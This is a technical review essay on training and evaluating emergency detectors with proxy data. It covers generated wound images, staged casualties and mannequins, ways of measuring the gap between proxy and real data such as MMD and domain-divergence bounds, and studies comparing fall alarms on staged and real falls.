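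A classifier learns most about where to draw the boundary between classes from examples close to that boundary. For severe bleeding, these might be a dark stain on a dark jacket, a wound on the side away from the camera, or mud that looks like blood. Adding another thousand pictures of bright red blood on a well-lit leg barely moves the boundary. Many of the generated images, especially those from gpt-image-1.5, were unrealistically clean, without the dirt, bad light and awkward angles of the originals.

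The generator is unlikely to do better, because a few hundred photographs contain few difficult cases, and with so few examples it must rely on what it learned from other data about how wounds look. Asking for variety may change only the background. The prompts for gpt-image-1.5 varied the person's age, gender and surroundings, yet its pictures still looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues compared generated images with the original photographs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of images are, and found that methods whose images were closer to the originals tended to bring larger gains.

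I would expect some of the 11% to 45% to come from the selection, however.

 People chose the examples for being coherent and clearly labelled, and a clearly labelled wound is usually an easy one to classify.

The selected images had some value as training data. When the researchers simply added them to the real photographs, the classifiers tended to give the same answer every time. When they applied AugMix to the combined set, the Img2Img examples improved on AugMix alone in four of the five tasks, by 1.1% for torso injuries and as much as 23.9% for arms. The IP-Adapter examples helped in three. All five methods made the leg task worse, by 4% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues see a modest benefit, mainly from methods that vary existing photographs, but they have no automatic way to select the images.

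### A test set of actors and mannequins

Throughout the study, "real" means photographed. The photographs show actors and medical mannequins in moulage, so the test set is itself a proxy. The study measured whether generated pictures help a classifier recognise staged injuries.

This could bias the results in either direction. A generator that drew blood more realistically than the make-up artists might score lower as a result, while one that exaggerated blood might score higher because stage blood is exaggerated too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 82.5% for bleeding to exaggerated, easily detected injuries in the generated pictures. If those injuries resembled stage blood, that would help explain why training on the pictures worked.

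The authors list other limitations. The trauma and welding tasks both involve judging appearance, so the results may not extend to other specialised fields. They ran each generator in a standard configuration, and more careful tuning or newer models might do better. They relied mainly on macro-recall and on DINOv2, which they also used to measure similarity between images. They warn that a better score on held-out images may not mean better performance in real use.

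### Vital signs from intensive care

Generated pictures cannot give an actor an abnormal pulse. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, tried to solve this for a battlefield triage system by combining drone video of healthy people with vital signs modelled on those of patients:

1. Young cadets wearing chest sensors acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking and then collapsing. They also crawled and ran as uninjured soldiers. A drone filmed them.
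2. The researchers trained a conditional variational autoencoder on MIMIC, a database with records of more than 90 intensive-care patients. One half of this model compresses a stretch of vital signs into a few numbers. The other half rebuilds a signal from those numbers and a diagnosis.
3. They put the cadets' recordings through the model with a patient's diagnosis attached: bleeding for the arm injury, cardiac arrest for the collapse, and brain injury for the head injury. They left the recordings of limping, crawling and running as they were.
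4. A classifier combined the vital signs with the video to identify what each cadet was acting.

Unlike healthy cadets, intensive-care patients are seriously ill, so their pulse and breathing can leave the healthy range and change together, as they would in a wounded soldier.

Time and treatment make the biggest differences. Ahmad and colleagues want to help medics during the "platinum ten minutes" after an injury, whereas patients in intensive care have often had hours or days of treatment. Transfusions replace lost blood, drugs speed up or slow down the heart, and a ventilator may set the breathing rate. Many patients are old, chronically ill and lying still in bed, while a wounded soldier may be twenty years old, terrified and out of breath from running. The diagnoses also match only loosely, since an arm wound may hardly bleed, a soldier who collapses may have fainted, and bleeding in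 intensive care may come from a stomach ulcer.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the altered signals by comparing the signals' averages with the patients' averages, and found that each acted injury was closest to the intended diagnosis. This is weak evidence, because the model had learned from those same patients to produce signals for those diagnoses. Averages also omit changes over time. A pulse that climbs steadily from 80 to 140 has the same average as one that stays at 110, but a medic would respond to them differently.

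The accuracy of the researchers' own network rose from 71.4% to 85.7% with the altered vital signs, while another network scored 85.7% with or without them. Almost every accuracy in the paper is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests the test set had seven clips or a small multiple of seven. If it had seven, the improvement came from one clip.

Another difficulty is that the choice of diagnosis depended on which injury the cadet was acting. If the researchers altered the test recordings to match the diagnosis, the vital signs revealed the answer. If they didn't, the test used healthy pulses, and the result is no evidence about wounded soldiers. Ahmad and colleagues describe the system as still limited for battlefield use.

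### Learning the make-up

Leakage occurs when a model has information during testing that it would not have in real use, such as vital signs that give away the answer. The most common form in this field is subject leakage, where the same person or mannequin appears in both the training and the test data.

Suppose a team photographs four mannequins, each with a missing leg, from four angles. If it randomly assigns 70% of the images to training, about 97% of the test images will show a mannequin that also appears in the training set. The model can then identify an amputation from a familiar wig or torn shirt rather than from the missing leg. A subject-wise split prevents this by keeping all images of each mannequin in either the training set or the test set.

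Testing a model on mannequins kept out of its training data doesn't prevent shortcuts that all the mannequins share. If every mannequin is missing a leg and every actor has both, the model can learn that plastic skin means amputation. It will then classify all the mannequins in the test set correctly but miss a real amputee. Make-up can have the same effect if every "bleeding" actor wears the same stage blood. Researchers could weaken these shortcuts by including mannequins with both legs, actors who are amputees, and uninjured actors with red paint on their clothes.

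Kim and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in their forest images. Detectors trained only on standing people often mistook tree trunks for people and failed to find people lying on the ground. They had apparently learned to detect upright shapes.

Generators can also cause leakage between training and test data. In the Pennsylvania study, StyleGAN2 partly memorised its training photographs. Of the bleeding images it generated, 1.28% were closer to a training photograph than any two training photographs were to each other. Zhang and colleagues had trained or adapted their generators only on the training subjects, so these near-copies did not compromise the test. If they had used all 362 images, the training data could have included near-copies of the test subjects' photographs, even though the photographs themselves were split correctly.

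### Remedies and their evidence

Subject-wise splits take almost no effort, though they are harder with video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Kim and colleagues kept all the frames of a video in the same split. In *AegisBench*, an audit of search-and-rescue detectors, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) used a republished version of the photographs by Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos, which had 5,755 images compared with 1,981 in the original. They grouped images by a shared part of the filename and kept each group in the same split. Neither method guarantees that the same actor won't appear on both sides of the split in different videos. A better split also makes a detector's score more believable without improving the detector.

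Training on varied proxies can improve a detector. In the forest study, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 42.2 on lying people after training on standing people only, and 61.0 after training on all poses. Its score on standing people also rose, from 58.0 to 63.1, so some of the improvement probably came from more images. The season of the training images mattered even more. The detector scored 18.7 in summer after training on winter images, compared with 65.9 after training on every season.

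Adding more proxy data of the same kind may help less. Hughes and colleagues enlarged their moulage collection from about 50 victims to about 500, but severe bleeding was still hard to classify reliably, and they trained a separate classifier for it.

A few real images can make synthetic ones more useful for training detectors. In *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a small set of real drone images to guide changes to computer-generated ones. Their program matched the colours and lighting to the real images, sharpened the tiny human figures, and deleted false figures that the diffusion model had added. Detectors trained on the altered images had an average precision 7.3 points higher than those trained on the unaltered ones, averaged across four datasets.

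Diffusion models probably worked better here because the task was easier. The simulator had already put people of roughly the right shape in known places, so the diffusion model only had to change how they looked, whereas in the Pennsylvania study it had to generate the injury too. Li and colleagues also tested general detection of people from the air, so their result doesn't show that a few real photographs would fix the problems with generated wounds. For many emergencies, even a few real examples are hard to get.

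Images altered to simulate difficult conditions can reveal a detector's weakness even when training on them doesn't fix it. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani, two high-school researchers, darkened daytime rescue images to the level of a dim dusk, three detectors found nobody. In 300 real drone images taken at night, only 2 of 759 people were detected. Further training on moderately darkened images raised recall on the darkest ones by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night images. Darkening a daytime photograph dims the whole image and doesn't reproduce the headlights, deep shadows and focusing problems that real night images may have.

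## Measuring the gap between proxy and real inputs

The term "proxy gap" covers both a difference between inputs and a difference in how well a detector performs on them. Developers can often measure the difference between inputs with only a handful of real recordings, but working out the difference in performance from it is much harder. For example, a developer can know how a darkened daytime photograph differs from a real night one without knowing how many people the detector will miss at night.

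### Four kinds of mismatch

Machine-learning researchers call the sensor's data the input, x, and the correct answer the label, y. Proxy data can differ from real cases in the inputs, in the labels, or in the relation between them.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the label for any given input stays the same. For example, actors may lie on clean grass at noon while real casualties lie in dust at dusk, but a picture of a bleeding leg should get the same label in either setting. In symbols, P(x) changes, while P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, does not.

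Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same appearance means something else. In an exercise, a red patch on a jacket nearly always marks a wound because the organisers put it there, but after a real explosion it may be someone else's blood.

Prevalence shift, which most researchers call label shift, is a change in how often each kind of case occurs, while each kind looks the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) gives medical diagnosis as an example, since the mix of diagnoses varies with time and place. Suppose half the actors in an exercise simulate severe bleeding, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. Then 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% of the casualties in a real accident are bleeding severely, the detector still finds 90% of them, but about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

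A support gap consists of real conditions that never occur in the proxy data, such as a casualty under a concrete slab with only one hand showing. Developers can sometimes correct for covariate shift by importance weighting, which gives more weight to the proxy examples that most resemble real inputs. Weighting can't help if nobody staged a buried casualty, because there is no example to weight.

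If real data can differ from the proxy in any way at all, estimating real performance becomes an ill-posed problem, as *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) puts it. Researchers therefore assume one kind of shift and work from there. The assumption can be badly wrong, because different causes can produce the same change in the inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which users will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a software fault replaces their play counts with zeros. They tested two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

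| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels, so it assumes that only the recording changed. Each worked well when its assumption was true, but when both changes happened together, each did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A rescue team could face the same ambiguity if casualties appeared unusually cool in thermal images, because the people might have lost heat or the camera might have drifted.

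### From thermometers to trained classifiers

The simplest way to compare a proxy with real people is to measure both with the same instrument and see whether the proxy falls within the human range. Dividing its difference from the human average by the standard deviation among people gives a common scale, which builders can use to find what to fix. If adults at a harbour weigh 80 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 15 kg, the 9.5 kg Aalborg doll is 4.7 standard deviations too light.

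However, a small sample gives a poor estimate of the human range. With measurements from five people, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The sample should also consist of people in the condition that the detector must find, rather than healthy volunteers. A proxy can fall within the human range on each separate measurement and still resemble no real person, like a mannequin with the height of a very tall man and the weight of a very small woman.

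Images contain too many numbers to compare one by one. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare whole distributions. It is the largest difference between the two averages that any function from a chosen set of smooth functions can produce. In practice, developers calculate its square from similarities between pairs of examples:

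MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(p, r)]

Here p and p′ are two independent proxy examples, r and r′ are two independent real ones, and E means the average. The kernel k measures the similarity of two examples. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. If the average similarity is 0.7 among proxies, 0.5 among real cases and 0.4 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.7 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

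With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that share a mean and variance, so MMD with that kernel could be zero even if real pulses include a few extreme values and the actors' pulses don't.

Even with a good kernel, MMD can detect only differences that are present in its input features. Developers usually take these features from a pretrained network instead of using raw pixels, and if that network represents blood and mud the same way, MMD will not detect the difference. Zhang and colleagues, who used DINOv2 features to compare generated injuries with staged ones, warn that distance between such features is not the same as distance that matters for the task.

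An MMD value is also hard to interpret alone. A common check is to shuffle the proxy and real labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. But Gretton and colleagues point out that no test has guaranteed performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. If a test on thirty real cases finds no difference, there may have been too few cases to detect one.

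Another approach is to train a classifier to tell proxy from real. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show how to turn its error into a distance. With equal numbers of proxy and real examples, the formula is:

distance = 2(1 − 2e)

where e is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers call this the proxy A-distance. "Proxy" in that name means an approximation to a theoretical distance and has nothing to do with mannequins. A classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect one gives 2. Developers should measure e on held-out people and mannequins, since a large network can memorise its training examples and make any two datasets look completely different.

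If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the distance is 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. However, the classifier may be relying on the mannequins' wigs and the gravel at the training ground. A detector that finds people by their outline may ignore both and find mannequins and people equally often.

A two-by-two table measures performance directly. Developers train one version of the detector on proxies and another on real data, then test each on both. Nousi, Mpampis and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection*, come close to this design. They took a person detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and tested it on pictures from a farm robot. They then trained it further on a mixture of COCO and farm pictures. The scores are average precision, out of 100:

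| Training pictures | Tested on COCO people | Tested on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.0 | 44.8 |
| COCO and farm | 36.8 | 60.7 |

Comparing two detectors on the same real test is more informative than comparing one detector's scores on two test sets, because those scores also depend on how difficult each set is. The original detector scored higher on the farm pictures than on COCO, perhaps because the farm pictures were easier, but training on similar pictures still raised its farm score by 15.9 points. Some of that gain may come from familiar fields or people, since all 805 labelled farm pictures came from one batch.

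For rare emergencies, the half of the table that needs real cases is mostly empty. Developers do have real footage without emergencies, and Nousi and colleagues also tested training on such footage. Further training on farm pictures with nobody in them reduced false detections, raising precision, the share of detections that were correct, from 70.1% to 78.9%. Recall, the share of people the detector found, hardly changed, from 55.4% to 55.5%.

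### A bound on the real error

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a detector can do on real data:

real error ≤ proxy error + ½d + λ

The proxy error is the share of proxy inputs that the detector gets wrong, which developers can measure.

The divergence, d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models can differ between proxy and real inputs. Any two models of the same type as the detector disagree on some fraction of the proxy inputs and some fraction of the real inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of models. Estimating d requires real inputs but no labels, because the calculation compares models only with one another.

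The last term, λ, is the sum of the proxy error and the real error of the best single model of that type for both kinds of data.

The detector's error on real inputs is at most the best joint model's error on real inputs plus the rate at which the two models disagree on those inputs. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the rate on proxy inputs, which is at most the sum of the two models' proxy errors. The joint model's real and proxy errors add up to λ, so the detector's real error is at most its proxy error plus ½d + λ.

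With a proxy error of 4%, a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 3%, the real error can be at most 17%. With a divergence of 1.8, the divergence term alone is 90%, so the bound is almost useless. An ordinary proxy-versus-real classifier only approximates d, because the theorem requires a classifier that can pick out disagreements between models. Such a classifier is usually more flexible, so it tends to find a larger divergence.

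The full theorem adds a margin for limited samples. For a simple linear model with nine features, 1,000 unlabelled examples from each side and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.58, which is more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 440,000 examples from each side. The bound is therefore much more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a detector.

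Its most troublesome term is λ. Suppose that everyone lying still in a drone exercise is playing a casualty, that 90% of the people lying still on a real beach are sunbathing, and that the two sets of pictures look exactly alike. A detector that always reports a casualty has a proxy error of zero, and the divergence is also zero, but the detector is wrong about 90% of the people lying still on the beach. No single model can do well on both sets, so λ accounts for all of the error. Calculating λ requires knowing who on the beach was ill.

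More footage of the beach would not help by itself. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that more unlabelled data gives a more precise description of the real inputs but cannot reveal which labelling rule applies to them, unless some assumption links the two datasets. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) notes that most methods for making proxy and real features more alike ignore λ because its value is unknown. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) reports that choosing a narrower type of model can lower the divergence but can also raise λ unnoticed.

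*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) acknowledges that developers typically assume λ is small. This is often reasonable, because if an experienced medic could correctly label both staged and real pictures, a flexible enough model probably could too. But checking the medic's answers requires real cases with confirmed outcomes.

### Small distances and large ones

The sunbather example shows that error can be very high even when the distance is zero. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which the inputs stay the same but random errors corrupt the labels, so comparing inputs could not reveal the change.

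The distance can also be small when the proxies lack a rare group of real casualties. Suppose 3% of real casualties are partly buried, no proxy is, and the other 97% match the proxies perfectly. The best proxy-versus-real classifier can recognise only the buried casualties and is wrong 48.5% of the time, which gives a distance of 0.06 out of 2. The detector might still miss all the buried casualties. Generated wounds can also resemble staged ones and still be too easy to classify.

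A large distance is weak evidence that the detector will fail, because much of it may come from features the detector doesn't use. Leest and colleagues make this point about software monitoring. A fault that removes a whole group of data columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating a single column may do serious damage. The classifier's mistakes and successes may be more useful than the distance calculated from them. For example, if the classifier identifies mannequins by their hands, the developer can test whether the detector relies on hands too.

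### Changing one property at a time

Developers can test whether a difference matters by changing only that difference. Leest and colleagues do this with data faults, reproducing a change on older records whose correct labels they know and measuring how the model's score changes. The same approach works with mannequins.

The Aalborg doll was nearly horizontal in two of the videos in which the detector missed it. To test whether posture matters, the researchers could drop the same doll twice at each of 20 places along the quay, once upright and once horizontal, at the same temperature and in the same clothes. Suppose the detector missed only the horizontal doll at nine places, missed only the upright doll at one, and gave the same result for both at the other ten. If posture made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The researchers could then repeat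 the drops with a cooler doll, a heavier one, or one with loose limbs.

Changing a feature of the mannequin can show whether a measured difference affects a detector's behaviour. If swapping the wig for a hat leaves every detection unchanged, the wig probably doesn't affect that detector, even if a classifier can easily spot it. A new version of the detector would need a new test, since retraining can change which features it uses.

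Some properties matter only in combination. Leest and colleagues note that the same data fault can be harmless in one population and damaging in another, so they reproduce changes together as well as separately. Similarly, if a system has both ordinary and thermal cameras, a mannequin's temperature may make no difference in daylight but determine whether the system finds it at night. Testing every combination of six properties with two settings each takes 64 conditions, while changing one property at a time takes seven, including the baseline. Most teams will have to choose a few likely combinations based on what they know about the sensor.

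The method covers only properties that someone thought to vary, and a simulated change may differ from the real one, as with the darkened rescue photographs.

### Predicting performance without labels

A running camera supplies plenty of unlabelled real input, and researchers have tried to estimate a detector's accuracy from that alone. The simplest method is to average the detector's confidence, so an average of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain why this tends to overestimate accuracy when conditions change. The method in effect compares the detector's output with its own decisions, which match that output at least as well as any other labels could, so a detector that is confidently wrong still gets a high estimate.

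Their alternative compares the proportion of each class in the model's output with its proportion in the original labelled data. On public radar recordings of a cargo ship and steel buoys, it estimated error better than earlier methods. But it assumes that the proportions stay about the same, which is seldom true for emergencies. Suppose half the examples in the proxy data are emergencies, compared with one in 1,000 in real use. A perfect detector would report an emergency in 0.1% of real inputs instead of 50%, and the method would estimate its error at 49.9%.

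*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It tested only how well each method ranked the models from worst to best, and counted a method as effective if its ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the true one. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar faults. None was effective on either of two sets of wildlife pictures from cameras in new places, which is closer to the case of a town installing a harbour camera on a different quay.

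The methods also did badly when models had learned shortcuts. On three datasets built around misleading correlations, at most one method was effective. One of these datasets, Waterbirds, tests whether a model recognises waterbirds pictured on land after training mostly on waterbirds pictured on water. A method called COT, which closely resembles the radar method, had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on these datasets to models that are confidently wrong. COT probably also failed because the test contained only waterbirds, so the better models reported more waterbirds and moved further from the proportions in the earlier data. A mannequin dataset could easily have both problems, since it could contain shortcuts such as plastic skin as well as far too many emergencies.

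Some newer methods use outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the tested model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, and reports consistent improvements. The second model helps only if it correctly identifies cases that the first misses, and it may have been trained on just as few real casualties. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with records in which past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. A rescue service has this problem if it confirms injuries only for the people it chose to examine. Their method tracked true performance on intensive-care records better than methods that ignored either the missing outcomes or the change in patients, but it depends on assumptions about how the two patient populations are related.

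Almost all unlabelled footage shows ordinary life, so even an accurate estimate of a detector's overall error is little help in judging its sensitivity to rare emergencies. If one input in 10,000 is an emergency, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

### From mannequin to volunteer to patient

Developers who have no real cases can still compare each proxy with a substitute closer to real cases. They might compare a mannequin with volunteers on the same quay, then use the same sensor to compare volunteers with hospital patients. MMD suits this approach because, with a suitable kernel, it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from mannequins to real casualties is therefore at most the sum of the distances from mannequins to volunteers, volunteers to patients, and patients to real casualties.

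Developers can chain detection rates in a similar way. Suppose a detector finds 90% of mannequins and 84% of volunteers in the same positions, and in a separate trial detection drops a further 10 points between volunteers and patients. A rough estimate for patients on the quay would be 74%. This estimate combines drops from two different settings and assumes they don't affect each other. But an irregular pulse that is easy to measure beside a hospital bed may be impossible to measure from a moving drone.

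The chained comparisons, from mannequin to volunteer and from volunteer to patient, also have to cover the same features at each step. Mannequins and volunteers can be compared by outline, heat and movement, but volunteers and patients differ most in pulse, breathing and skin colour, which the first comparison leaves out. A close match in outline between mannequins and volunteers does not offset an unknown difference in pulse between volunteers and patients.

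The gap between volunteers and patients is particularly hard to measure. In a paired trial, a volunteer can stand exactly where the mannequin stood but cannot be asked to haemorrhage. Blood donors lose about half a litre under supervision, which could produce a mild version of some of the changes haemorrhage causes. Hospital patients can be much more seriously ill, but most have already had treatment, and those who agree to take part may be the more stable ones.

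Many published chains of comparisons stop before reaching patients. The Aalborg comparison went from a doll to volunteers who jumped, and Zhang and colleagues went from generated wounds to actors and mannequins in make-up. A study that reached hospital patients would still lack the last step, to casualties in rubble or water. Measuring that step requires recordings of real casualties with confirmed injuries, and a team with enough of those could test its detector on them directly.

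## Detectors tested on staged events and then on real ones

Researchers who build wearable fall alarms are among the few who have tested the same detectors on both staged and real emergencies. In 2012, Bagalà and colleagues published what they believed was the first systematic comparison. This was the test, mentioned earlier, of thirteen algorithms on 29 real falls. All thirteen used an accelerometer worn at the waist or on the trunk.

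In *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) reviewed 22 studies that used real falls. They reported that one group of fall detection algorithms had averaged 91% sensitivity and 99% specificity on staged falls. On real falls, the same algorithms averaged 57.0% sensitivity and 83.0% specificity. The algorithm with the best balance of results found 24 of the 29 real falls (82.8%). When Bagalà and colleagues ran the algorithms on a full day of recordings from each of three patients, they counted between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

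Two of the thirteen algorithms distort these averages. Their designers had recommended setting the threshold to catch every fall in a database, and Bagalà and colleagues set it with the same 29 falls they used for the test. Both algorithms therefore found all 29, but they also mistook more than 80% of the active minutes for falls. Without them, mean specificity rises to about 95% and mean sensitivity drops to about 49%, which means that the other eleven algorithms missed about half of the real falls on average.

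The best-balanced algorithm had a sensitivity and a specificity of 100% in its designers' own tests, in which ten young volunteers performed 240 falls. It also raised about 0.6 false alarms a day while older volunteers went about their normal lives. On the patients' recordings, it missed five falls and raised about five false alarms a day. Both false-alarm rates came from ordinary daily life, so acting can't explain the difference. The patients probably moved differently from the healthy volunteers, for example by dropping into chairs.

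### Why the alarms missed real falls

Volunteers know they are about to fall and intend to reach the floor, whereas someone who trips at home tries to stay upright, perhaps by grabbing a table or taking a quick step. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier comparison of backward falls, in which acceleration varied much more in the real falls than in the staged ones. The researchers who made that comparison thought this was partly because people tried to recover their balance or avoid injury.

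Bagalà and colleagues found that many real impacts were too weak to cross the detectors' thresholds. Padded floors should have the opposite effect. A mattress should soften staged impacts, which would lead developers to set low thresholds that harder real impacts cross easily. The mattress may matter more for its effect on the volunteer, who has little reason to break the fall. Broadley and colleagues similarly argue that people are likely to suppress protective reflexes when they know they will land safely.

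Real falls also end in places that laboratory tests seldom include. Bagalà and colleagues recorded 32 falls, three of which they later excluded for sensor problems. Four of the 32 ended on a bed or sofa, and in another four the person hit a wall or locker before the floor. The best-balanced algorithm mostly missed falls with a light impact like these. Other algorithms registered a fall only if the wearer ended up lying flat, so they missed people who landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a walking frame.

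Developers had chosen most of the thresholds using staged falls, and each extra condition was one more that a real fall might not meet. One group had developed eight of the algorithms with three middle-aged volunteers who fell onto a mattress. Going by the published accuracy figures, adding a minimum falling speed to one of these algorithms reduced the number of real falls it detected from 14 to 9. The condition also reduced false alarms from 65 to 30, but much of the drop in detection had not shown up in tests on staged falls.

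The people in the staged and real falls also differ in age and health. But the real falls are not typical of older people either, because nine patients with progressive supranuclear palsy had 30 of the 32. More than half were backward falls, and only two happened outdoors. An older person who trips over a kerb may hit the ground much harder, and these algorithms might detect that more easily.

### More realistic acting and real training data

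Developers can try to make staged falls more realistic. Aziz and colleagues drew on surveillance video from long-term care homes. About 48% of the falls there happened while people were walking, and the most common cause was a badly judged shift of body weight. Ten young adults used video clips to learn to imitate seven common types of fall. They also performed near-falls, in which they lost their balance and recovered. The researchers used recordings of these staged falls and near-falls to train a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between two classes.

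The trained model found 8 of 10 real falls by older people. It raised 10 false alarms in 214 hours at a care home (about one a day) and 26 in 172 hours among hospital patients (just under four a day). These results are at least as good as those of the best-balanced algorithm from 2012, but with only ten falls the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Patients with progressive supranuclear palsy had nine of the ten falls, and one patient had both of the falls the model missed. Aziz and colleagues also changed the type of algorithm and did not train it on ordinary staged falls for comparison, so it is unclear how much the better acting helped.

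Their test on young adults shows how an alarm can look better when its wearers rarely set it off by mistake. Five volunteers aged 26 to 35 wore the sensors for nearly 29 hours without a single false alarm. At the older participants' average rate, two or three false alarms would be expected in that time, and only about 7% of such tests would have none. A developer who tested the alarm only on young people could have reported perfect specificity.

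Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, trained their models on real falls rather than staged ones. They used 143 falls from 40 people with a moderate to high risk of falling, and 180 daytime hours of ordinary activity from 15 people. They tested each model on people left out of its training data. Their most promising model detected 81.1% of falls and raised 0.56 false alarms an hour, or about one every two hours. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to about one every 17 hours, but the model then detected only 53.8% of falls.

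Palmerini and colleagues considered one false alarm every two hours unacceptable for a product, so training on real falls was not enough to produce a usable alarm. The model trained on imitated falls had a similar sensitivity and far fewer false alarms, but we can't tell from these two studies which kind of training is better, because they tested different people, used different methods and had very different numbers of falls.

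A detector that works on one set of real falls can also fail on another. Palmerini and colleagues tested an older algorithm whose designers had reported that it detected 80% of real falls, with about one false alarm a day. On the new recordings, it detected 30.1% of falls and raised 0.82 false alarms an hour. Staging can't explain the difference, because both tests used real falls. Possible reasons include the wearers' illnesses, the sensors, and differences in how the two research teams implemented the algorithm.

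Detectors can perform much better when they are built for one group of patients. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a review, describes a system that combined wearable sensors with wireless beacons around the home. It detected 92% of real falls and raised 0.65 false alarms a day. However, the developers had only 270 seconds of fall data, and they tested the system on the same patient group they had built it for.

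### How much of the gap real data closed

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on training data in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*. They trained six methods on 465 staged falls by 14 volunteers and tested them on staged and real falls. They also trained the same methods on real falls and tested them on people left out of the training data. The 150 real falls, by 54 people, came from FARSEEING, a shared European collection.

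The table gives F1 scores. The last column shows how much of the drop from the staged test to the real one disappeared when the method was trained on real falls.

| Method | Trained on staged, tested on staged | Trained on staged, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on real | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 69% |
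| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 65% |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 61% |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 35% |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 | None |

When trained on real recordings, four of the six methods recovered between about 60% and 75% of the drop in performance. Some of the remaining drop may occur because real falls are harder to recognise, whatever the training data. The real recordings also included older people's ordinary movements, captured with the same sensors as the test data, so the real falls may not account for all of the improvement.

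When trained on staged falls and tested on real recordings, the same four methods found only 24% to 48% of the falls, though 79% to 90% of their alarms were correct. FallLM's readable rules help explain the missed falls. It describes each movement with a few symbols and a label for the size of the impact. After training on staged falls, it associated falls with hard impacts, and its 20 strongest fall patterns all involved an impact above 2.5 times gravity. After training on real falls, its patterns also included impacts between 1.8 and 2.5 times gravity.

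Aderinola and colleagues conclude that staged scores are a poor guide to real performance. Their results support this for detectors trained only on staged falls, among which FallLM scored lowest on staged falls and highest on real ones. But the four methods with the best staged scores were also the best four after training on real falls. A staged benchmark may therefore help a developer choose a method to train on real data, even if it is a poor predictor of how that method will perform on real falls when trained only on staged ones.

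The developer might not need a huge number of real falls. Most methods came close to their best scores with 25% to 50% of the available training falls, or about 28 to 56 falls. With only two training falls, most methods detected almost no falls. FallLM did best in that case, but its average score was only about 0.35.

These scores still don't measure how a detector would perform in daily use, because each test recording lasted 20 minutes and contained one fall. If those 20 minutes were typical of daily life, a detector with the scores QUANT reached after training on real falls would raise roughly one false alarm every two hours, close to the rate Palmerini and colleagues found with falls from the same collection.

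The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Jochen Klenk, a researcher at the Robert Bosch Hospital in Stuttgart, co-wrote the 2012 comparison, the 2017, 2020 and 2026 studies, and the 2018 review, and much of the data came from overlapping research projects. The field would benefit from a large dataset collected by a different group from people who rarely fall.

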